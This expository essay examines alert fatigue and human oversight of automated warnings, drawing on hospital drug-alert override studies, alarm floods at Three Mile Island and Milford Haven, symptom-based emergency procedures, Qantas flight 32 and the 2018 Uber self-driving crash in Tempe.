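Clinicians override an alert when they go ahead with an order despite the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Two later reviews pooled results for drug-drug interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found a rate of 79.8%. Neither average is a good estimate for a particular hospital, because rates in the preprint's individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

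Many overrides are justified. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to check for side effects with blood tests. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one interaction alert in eleven required action before the next regular visit.

To separate justified overrides from mistakes, researchers usually have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and compare the decision with guidelines. Poly and colleagues' table of results shows that reviewers approved of at least 83% of allergy overrides in every study that rated them separately. For interactions, the share ranged from 0% to 84%. (The review's abstract gives wider ranges than its table.)

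One of these studies followed patients in intensive care in 2016 and 2017. Multiplying its override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate gives the number of wrong overrides per 100 alerts:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 14 |
| Interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17 |
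| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |

Clinicians overrode dose alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their overrides of dose alerts were wrong more than four times as often. The override rate alone would not show this difference. Judgements about which overrides are appropriate also vary between studies. Another intensive-care study, covering nearly the same months, rated 88.8% of dose overrides appropriate.

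Wrong overrides seem to matter for patients. In the study behind the table, they were six times as likely as appropriate ones to accompany actual or potential harm from a drug, according to a summary by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals and doctors.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Clinicians may ignore alerts because they are overloaded with more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort through, in which case the remedy is fewer uninformative alerts or less work. Or they may be desensitised, having seen the same alert so often that they no longer respond to it, in which case the remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

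One study covered three and a half years of records from 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York. The software showed clinicians about 326,000 drug alerts about interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The median clinician received 966 drug alerts and 4,227 reminders a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

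Ancker and colleagues measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits a clinician had each year. They measured its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the number of illnesses the patients had, and for drug alerts they also counted laboratory tests and sets of standard orders. Nobody could read more than a million alerts to see which were useful, so they instead calculated the share that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

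The amount of work made no measurable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with more visits than the median accepted 21.8%, and the rest accepted 20.6%. But clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8%, compared with 26.7% for the rest. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower rate.

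These are relative reductions, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% acts on 0.6 per visit, while one who gets four and accepts 14% acts on 0.56. The fourth reminder takes up time without increasing the number that clinicians act on, at least if the comparison between clinicians also holds for one clinician over time. The results for drug alerts were in the same direction but less certain, because acceptance was already too low to fall much.

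To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If clinicians were getting used to the reminders, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

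The study is stronger evidence for overload from too many alerts than against the alternatives. Visits per year are a poor measure of how rushed doctors are, because a part-time doctor can have few visits and still be short of time in every one. The records also did not show how much time clinicians had for each alert, so the study could not test the capacity condition. The test for desensitisation included no drug alerts, and people who already received thousands of alerts a year may have stopped responding to new ones before the study began. In an experiment cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to alerts about referring patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

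The most useful result for designers is that once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Repeats made up nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts. Clinicians may override them out of habit, or because the same decision is sensible each time. Either way, if software stopped repeating an alert after an override, clinicians would have accepted only about one in a thousand of the repeats it withheld. The software would still need to show the alert again if the dose or the patient's condition changed.

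### An overdose that passed every check

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he was supposed to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening but took 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the university, reconstructed what happened in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

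The doctor who placed the order was still in training. She wanted 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet, and typed "160". But the field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied her number by the boy's weight, 38.6 kilograms. It showed an overdose alert, which she dismissed. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue*, a guide from the US government's agency for healthcare quality.

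The order went next to Benjamin Chan, the children's pharmacist. According to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, Chan had to approve every drug order for the hospital's young patients before it could reach a nurse. He also received an overdose alert and dismissed it. Nothing in the display marked the overdose as an emergency for either of them. An alert for a dose 38 times too large looked much like one for a dose slightly above the limit.

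A robot then packed the tablets. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a doctor's commentary, suggests that a pharmacist counting them by hand would probably have questioned the order. EyeWorld notes that the nurse had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a drip. The tablets filled half a cup, but when she scanned them, the computer confirmed that they matched the order. Wachter, who later asked her about it, told The World (2016) that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills". Hours later the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

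The hospital had several checks, but they were not independent. The scan compared the tablets with the order, so it could only confirm a mistake that was already in the order. The doctor had some reason to rely on the pharmacist, who would review her work, and the nurse had some reason to rely on the doctor and pharmacist, who had both approved the dose. The scan's confirmation gave the nurse another reason to trust it. The clearest sign of trouble was the heap of tablets, but the person who saw it had no experience of what a normal dose looked like.

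### Interrupting only for the worst

Hospitals can sort alerts into tiers, so that the software interrupts the doctor for dangerous drug combinations and shows minor ones less prominently or not at all. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that checked for interactions with the same service, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

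Doctors accepted 100% of the top-tier alerts because these were hard stops, which means that the software would not process the order until the doctor cancelled one of the two drugs. The figure therefore does not show that doctors read these alerts more carefully. Doctors at this hospital also accepted more of the moderately severe alerts, which they could override, and this is better evidence that tiers help people pay attention. But the comparison covers only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

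Labelling an alert as severe is not enough to stop prescribers from overriding it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the hospital classed as very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination, an anticoagulant tablet with an injected blood thinner. The software also searched for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant test results.

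Severity describes how bad the harm would be, but a doctor also needs to know how likely it is in this patient. People will still learn to click past a tier of alerts that contains thousands of severe but improbable dangers. Making those alerts hard stops would be dangerous, because it would block prescriptions for the many patients who need both drugs.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

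Machine learning could make alerts more specific to the patient. A program can learn from past records which combinations of drug, test result and medical history tend to need a change in treatment, and show alerts only for those. In signal detection terms, this could increase sensitivity (*d′*), whereas switching off the less severe alerts only makes the criterion stricter.

At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a commercial system called MedAware reportedly produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 article that restates earlier results.

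The eightfold increase may refer to changes per alert, as the figure for relevance appears to. If so, MedAware prompted only about 8 changes for every 100 that the older software prompted. Doctors would have been interrupted far less but would also have made far fewer changes, and the article does not establish whether the missing changes mattered. MedAware also generates alerts that the existing software would not have produced, and these made up 68.2% of its alerts in a study at two Boston medical centres.

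More recent work leaves the effect on patients uncertain. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested a machine-learning system called MedGuard on outpatient prescriptions. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than with ordinary alerts. One author was affiliated with a technology company. A September 2026 review, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, describes a prototype called HELIOT that beat rule-based allergy alerts when tested on invented patients. Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, finds that software that learns from prescribers' responses which alerts to suppress has proved feasible in single-site studies.

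Training a filter on prescribers' responses is risky because doctors also override alerts they should have heeded, and the filter may perpetuate those mistakes. In the intensive-care study, such a filter would have learned to suppress nearly all dose alerts, although reviewers thought clinicians were wrong to override more than half of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of this risk and instead looks for evidence in the record that the patient had already tolerated the drug. This is a better basis for suppressing an alert because it does not depend on whether a tired doctor clicked past it.

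### What hospitals lose by removing alerts

A serious objection to removing alerts is that any rule for doing so will eventually remove one that would have prevented harm. The size of that loss depends on how many of the alerts people heed. Clinicians in the intensive-care study heeded only about 3 of every 100 dose alerts. If the alerts were switched off, patients would lose whatever protection those three gave. The 54 alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode protected no one, although a better display might have led clinicians to heed some of them.

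Alerts may also prevent less harm than their designers hoped. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies comparing care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimated reduction in the odds of these interactions was 14%, with an interval from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. The alerts may still have a worthwhile benefit, so these results do not justify switching them all off.

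One hospital's experience suggests that carefully removing alerts can work. *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes how staff switched off an alert for deteriorating patients because clinical teams were already noticing the decline before the alert fired. The hospital found no evidence that patients waited longer for more intensive care. Staff time spent on all the alerts it changed fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. However, this is the hospital's own account, and a rare delay could easily go unnoticed.

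Fear of blame can lead hospitals to keep useless alerts, because a hospital that turns an alert off has to defend that decision, while one that leaves it on can point to the person who overrode it. *Alert fatigue as a consequence of external accountability approaches to patient safety* (Hussain, 2021) traces alert fatigue to the way outside bodies hold hospitals to account. A case in CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) shows how responsibility can fall on one person. A pharmacist at a rehabilitation centre overrode an alert that a dose of the heart drug digoxin exceeded the daily maximum, and did not phone the doctor, which hospital policy required. The patient received ten times the intended dose. But the error had begun earlier, with a home medication list that gave the dose without its unit and that nobody had checked when they should have.

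Keeping an alert that almost everyone overrides shifts blame to clinicians without protecting patients. A hospital can remain accountable after removing such an alert if it records its reasons, reviews a sample of the orders that would have triggered the alert, and restores it if harm appears. Sometimes the hospital can also prevent the error that the alert was meant to catch. AHRQ describes a patient who received too much phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, after a doctor in training overrode a dose alert. The ordering software had defaulted to "three times a day", and the hospital changed the default to once a day.

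## Alarms and emergency procedures in control rooms

A single fault in a power station or refinery can set off dozens of alarms within a minute. The equipment is connected, so when a pump stops, the pressure, temperature and flow change in the pipes and tanks around it, and each change can trigger another alarm. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Operators have to work out what has happened while the plant keeps changing.

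Plant owners can limit the number of alarms and write emergency procedures that work even when operators don't yet know what has gone wrong. Accidents in the 1970s and 1990s persuaded the industry to do both.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the cooling water around the core grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to relieve the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump had stopped. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

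In the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off, according to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones and pick out the rest. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

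A light on the panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other clues included the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, but a small leak often kept the pipe nearly that hot. When the reading climbed that morning, eventually to 285°F, the shift supervisor thought the pipe was still hot from the valve's brief opening.

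The most misleading instrument was the gauge on the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole system held. But the valve at the top of the tank was stuck open, which made the level rise even as the system lost water. Later, steam bubbles in the reactor pushed more water into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control.

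Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator who thought the system was nearly full shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water began to boil in the reactor a minute after that. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps running.

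The emergency procedures were little help because each covered a particular accident, so the operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. They expected a leak to lower both the pressure and the water level. A senior engineer who arrived at 4:45 a.m. told the commission that he had never seen a high water level with low pressure. The procedure for a stuck relief valve also omitted a warning that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the backup valve.

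Unlike other investigators, the Kemeny Commission did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, though it agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, had urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it had not done so.

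Fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident, because the light and the level gauge would still have misled the operators, who had been trained to cut the flow. But the operators might have had more time to notice that the falling pressure contradicted their diagnosis.

### Acting without a diagnosis

Procedures that start from a named accident are called event-based. The operator diagnoses the cause from the alarms, such as a turbine fault, a loss of feedwater or a leak, and opens the matching procedure. This works well when the diagnosis is right, because the steps are specific to the fault. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator may follow every step correctly and still make things worse. Two faults at once can also produce a pattern of alarms that matches none of the procedures.

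Symptom-based procedures start from what the instruments show. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued new requirements for how power companies write and maintain their emergency procedures, according to Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*. The new procedures for Westinghouse reactors let operators reduce the emergency water flow only if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the moment when the operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow. A different company built that reactor, so the comparison illustrates the method, not the plant's own later procedures.

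| Condition for reducing the flow | Three Mile Island, about 4½ minutes in |
|---|---|
| The water is safely below its boiling point | Doubtful: it began to boil a minute later |
| The steam generators can remove heat | No: they had boiled dry |
| Pressure is stable or rising | No: it had been falling |
| The pressurizer holds enough water | Yes |

The operators acted on the last condition, the only one that clearly held. The newer rule would have required them to leave the pumps running even if they still believed that the relief valve had closed and did not know about the leak.

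The same procedures include a regular check on six vital functions, which Westinghouse lists in order of priority. Operators must keep the nuclear reaction stopped, cool the core, give the heat somewhere to go, keep the reactor vessel intact, keep the containment building sealed, and hold the right amount of water in the cooling system. For each function, an operator uses a few plant readings to follow a short decision tree to one of four levels, from "satisfied" to "jeopardy".

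Suppose that the pumps which circulate the cooling water have stopped. Study notes for the Salem plant in New Jersey, *EOP-CFST-1 — Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, give an example of the top level of danger for core cooling. The operator looks at the temperature sensors above the core and the gauge for water in the reactor vessel. If the five hottest sensors read above 700°F and the gauge reads 39% or less, the crew turns at once to the procedure for restoring core cooling. Its main aim is to get water into the reactor, whether the water escaped through a broken pipe, a stuck valve or something nobody has thought of. (The notes are unofficial, and other plants use different values.)

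Crews still try to identify the fault. In the Westinghouse system, they first confirm that the reactor has shut down, then look for signs of common accidents and follow a specific procedure if they recognise one. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking the six functions. If one of them is in serious danger, the crew leaves the specific procedure and deals with that function first, so the crew doesn't depend on having diagnosed the fault correctly.

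European operators use similar methods. EDF Energy bases the emergency procedures in one of its reactor safety documents on a "State Oriented Approach". In *Comments by Reviewer*, Lemmetty, Nguyen and Oury (2018) proposed that an international safety guide describe symptom-based procedures as able to resolve "some" of the limitations of event-based ones. The qualification is sensible because a procedure that relies on plant readings still fails if the readings are wrong.

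### How many alarms a person can handle

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several of its processing units. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the units back to normal. In one unit, a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled and overflowed into the pipes that lead to the flare, which burns off waste gas. One of these pipes, weakened by corrosion, broke and released a cloud of about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The cloud exploded and injured 26 people, none seriously.

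The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act on it. The refinery had also given most of its alarms a high priority, so the priorities did little to show which ones mattered.

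HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also blames poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Reducing the alarms alone would not have revealed that a valve was shut, but an overview might have shown that more liquid was entering a vessel than leaving it.

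The accident helped persuade the industry to set limits on alarm rates. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a group of industrial companies, published a guide called EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed ten years later with a standard, ISA-18.2. Their main figures are for one operator:

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable rate in normal running | Less than one every 10 minutes | About 150 a day, or one every 10 minutes |
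| Highest manageable rate in normal running | One every 5 minutes | About 300 a day, or one every 5 minutes |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, and the plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one |

Three Mile Island and Milford Haven both fall in EEMUA's worst category, in which operators are likely to abandon the alarm system. Faust's wish to throw away his panel fits that description.

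The limits on alarm rates are based more on experience than on experiments. No experiment has shown that performance drops sharply above ten alarms in ten minutes. Before EEMUA wrote its guide, HSE commissioned Matthew Bransby and Jane Jenkinson to study alarm systems at British refineries, chemical plants and power stations. They asked operators how well they coped with alarms. Engineers turned this experience into round numbers, and ISA-18.2 adopted similar ones.

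The figures are nevertheless reasonable given the capacity condition, which requires enough time for every check. At 300 alarms a day, an operator has just under five minutes for each. That is plenty for an alarm that requires pressing one button, but it may be too little if the operator has to send a colleague across the site to inspect a pump. An operator could therefore be overloaded on a plant that meets the standard.

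A plant with 140 alarms a day is within the comfortable limit for the daily average even if 120 of them arrive in the same ten minutes, so ISA-18.2 also limits how often such floods occur. The flood limit is much harder to meet. Engineers can lower the daily average by fixing a few faulty sensors that set off alarms all day, but they must redesign the alarms to prevent a flood.

Engineers usually start by reviewing every alarm and writing down what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response, so if nobody can name a response, the message belongs in a log. Engineers can also program the system to hide alarms that are consequences of another alarm. When a pump stops, the operator needs to know about the pump but probably doesn't need separate alarms for low flow at six points downstream.

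Hiding alarms automatically can conceal a second fault, a risk that deleting useless alarms does not carry. If one of the six pipes has also burst, the software will hide the low-flow alarm that would have been the only sign of it. Designers can reduce this risk by hiding an alarm only for as long as the stopped pump would explain it, and by keeping hidden alarms on a list that operators can open.

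### Measuring how demanding a procedure is

Alarm limits count how much arrives, but a procedure with ten steps can be easy or very hard. Jinkyun Park and his colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed a way to calculate the difference from the written text. Their first version, step complexity (2001), combines three scores. One is for the amount of information the operator must handle, another for the logic that connects the actions, and a third for the number of actions. In 2007, Park and Wondea Jung expanded it into a measure of task complexity called TACOM, adding scores for how much knowledge of the plant the actions require and how much the operator must decide without detailed instructions. The formula is

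*TACOM* = √(*α* × *SIC*² + *β* × *SLC*² + *γ* × *SSC*² + *δ* × *AHC*² + *ε* × *EDC*²)

Here *SIC* is the information score, *SLC* the logic score, *SSC* the size score, *AHC* the knowledge score and *EDC* the decision score. The Greek letters are weights that add up to 1.

Each score is an entropy, a measure of variety from information theory. The analyst draws the actions as boxes joined by arrows and sorts similar boxes into groups. If *p* is the share of boxes in a group, the entropy is

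*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. The entropy is zero if all the boxes are alike and highest if they are all different. For the logic score, two boxes are alike if they have the same number of arrows coming in and the same number going out. For the size score, they are alike only if they connect to exactly the same neighbours, which is rare, so this score mostly grows with the number of actions.

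An invented procedure has six actions: check the pressure, start a pump, check the water level, open a valve, check the temperature, and report. In the linear version, the operator does all six in order. The first box has no arrow coming in, the middle four each have one coming in and one going out, and the last has none going out. These three groups hold 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 of the boxes, which gives a logic score of 1.25.

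In the branching version, the operator starts the pump only if the pressure is low and opens the valve only if the water level is low. Each check has two arrows going out, and the action after each optional step has two coming in. Only the pump and valve boxes are still alike, so there are five groups, and the logic score rises to 2.25. The table also includes a linear procedure with 20 actions. To keep the example simple, the table combines only the logic and size scores, weighted equally.

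| | Six actions, linear | Six actions, branching | Twenty actions, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic score | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.57 |
| Size score | 2.58 | 2.58 | 4.32 |
| Combined | 2.03 | 2.42 | 3.08 |

Making two steps optional raises the combined score by about a fifth, even though the number of actions is the same and the operator may do fewer of them. The long list has the simplest logic but the highest combined score. Replacing a procedure's branches with a list of every case in order could therefore make it harder overall. The exact totals depend on the weights, which researchers must estimate from data on how people perform.

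Park's team compared the scores with the time that crews needed for emergency tasks in a training simulator, and crews took longer on average over tasks with higher scores. The scores are therefore useful for estimating whether a crew can finish in time, but this test is fairly easy to pass because any measure that grows with the number of actions should predict time to some extent. It matters more how much better the full score predicts time than a count of the steps does.

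The evidence on errors is weaker. Podofillini, Park and Dang (2013) calculated scores for five tasks that crews had attempted in simulator experiments. Crews failed more often at tasks with higher scores, and the scores mostly separated the easy tasks from the difficult ones. However, the study covered only five tasks, the failure rates were uncertain because few crews took part, and one of the researchers had developed the measure. The scores are better suited to comparing two drafts of a procedure than to predicting how often people will make mistakes when following it.

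A score based on a procedure's text also leaves out the conditions in which people use the procedure, such as the time of day, the number of alarms ringing and how stressed they are. Acute stress tends to make people lose their place, so it probably does more harm in a procedure with many branches.

### Fifty minutes of correct checklists

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of the Airbus A380's four engines burst. Fragments tore through the wing and cut wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report lists failures in systems including electrical power, brakes, flight controls, fuel and the remaining engines.

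The A380 has a monitoring system that detects faults, sorts them by urgency and shows the pilots a checklist for each. The system is meant to spare them from searching a manual, and on this flight it worked largely as Airbus intended. But each failure produced its own message, and many messages listed several actions. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. They had that long because the aircraft was still controllable and could circle near the airport. They also had five pilots in the cockpit, two of them only because the airline was assessing the captain that day.

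A slow procedure can be fatal when a fire is spreading. In 1998, the crew of Swissair Flight 111 noticed smoke while flying over the Atlantic, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes later. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the airline's smoke checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete.

The fuel checklists called for the Qantas crew to move fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft. The crew decided against it because fuel was streaming from the wing and they did not know which tanks and pipes were still intact. The instruction was sound for an imbalance in a working fuel system, but this system was damaged.

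Richard de Crespigny, the captain, writes in his book *QF32* (2012) that keeping track of everything that had failed was overwhelming, so he asked what still worked. He imagined building a simple light aircraft from the remaining parts, with enough power, control and braking to fly and land. This is much like checking a reactor's vital functions, since he needed only a short list of things to protect and could leave the causes of the failures for later.

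The pilots then tested how the aircraft handled at landing speed and used software to calculate whether it could stop on the runway. The software at first returned no result for this combination of faults. The runway was dry, so they removed the entries that mattered only on a wet one, and the software then calculated that the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres to spare. It landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed, and nobody on board was hurt.

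### Emergencies that the authors did not foresee

The captain's success could be an argument against simple procedures. A short list of steps leaves out special cases, so it may fail in an unusual emergency, when people need help most. But writing procedures for more cases brings back the problem of choosing the right one. Relying on the operators' judgement is also risky. At Three Mile Island, they overrode an automatic safety system when they were confident that they understood the situation.

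In a 1994 study by Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis, nuclear crews in difficult simulated emergencies needed to do more than follow their symptom-based procedures. They also had to form their own picture of what was happening, notice when a step did not suit the situation, and work out what to do about it.

In a later international study at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 crews dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator. In the basic version, 13 of them identified and isolated the damaged generator within the researchers' time limit. In a harder version, the crews had the same procedures, but a steam pipe also broke and the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing. Only 7 of the 14 crews succeeded in time.

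Part of that study resembled the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve kept leaking after the crew had tried to close it. All seven crews ordered the backup valve closed within the five minutes allowed when the panel showed the relief valve as open, but none of the seven did when the panel showed it as closed. Five minutes is a strict limit, and the crews might have found the leak later. Still, operators were slow to doubt an indicator even after thirty years of better procedures.

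These results are a reason to keep the simple procedure for protecting vital functions and to train people to recognise when it no longer fits. How much freedom operators have to depart from the procedure could depend on what happens if they are wrong. The Qantas crew's decision not to move fuel left the aircraft as it was, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island took away water that was protecting the core. A plant could let operators postpone an optional step on their own judgement but require a second person, or a fixed set of readings, before anyone switches off a safety system.

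A computerised procedure can reduce what the operator has to track by showing the current step beside the readings it requires and keeping the operator's place. Some also check the conditions automatically. Sharolyn Converse (1995) tested one such system with eight teams of two licensed reactor operators, who used a paper procedure for one simulated accident and the computer for another. They made half as many errors with the computer but took longer to start the procedure. In normal operation, their times and numbers of errors were similar with both methods, and they did not consistently find either more demanding.

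Halving the errors is a large benefit, though eight teams are a small sample. The slower start matters most in accidents that leave only a minute or two to act, and crews usually memorise the first actions for such accidents.

In a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, John O'Hara and colleagues (2000) warned that operators can lose sight of where they are in a computerised procedure, and what comes next, when the screen shows one step at a time. Roth and O'Hara (2002) studied crews at a plant that was introducing computerised procedures. The supervisor could work through a procedure with much less help, because the computer supplied readings that the other operators used to call out. This gave the others more time to watch the plant, but they could also lose track of what the supervisor was doing, and the crews had to learn new ways of keeping one another informed.

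## The test driver in the Tempe crash of 2018

The driver of a self-driving test car may have almost nothing to do for hours, which can be just as dangerous as the overload that gets control-room operators into trouble.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental system that steered, accelerated and braked by itself along a mapped route. An employee sat in the driver's seat in case the system made a mistake.

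The test driver had a short protocol, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over if a collision threatened. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which took one or two touches. The car's last takeover request came 19 minutes before the crash, and she took over three seconds after the request.

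### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber also had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

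| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
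| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to turn the wheel |

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the driver to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. Uber had made the criterion for emergency braking stricter and was relying on the driver to catch the dangers that the car would then miss.

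Volvo's emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The car was coming out of a curve when it first detected her, and drivers in a curve tend to look only along their own lane. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds could still have stopped in time. The test driver's average workload was very low, but she had to be ready at every moment to react within a few seconds.

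### One driver and an unwatched camera

The driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes out of 31.5. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the stretch of road where she would hit Herzberg on the next lap. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data show no activity then.

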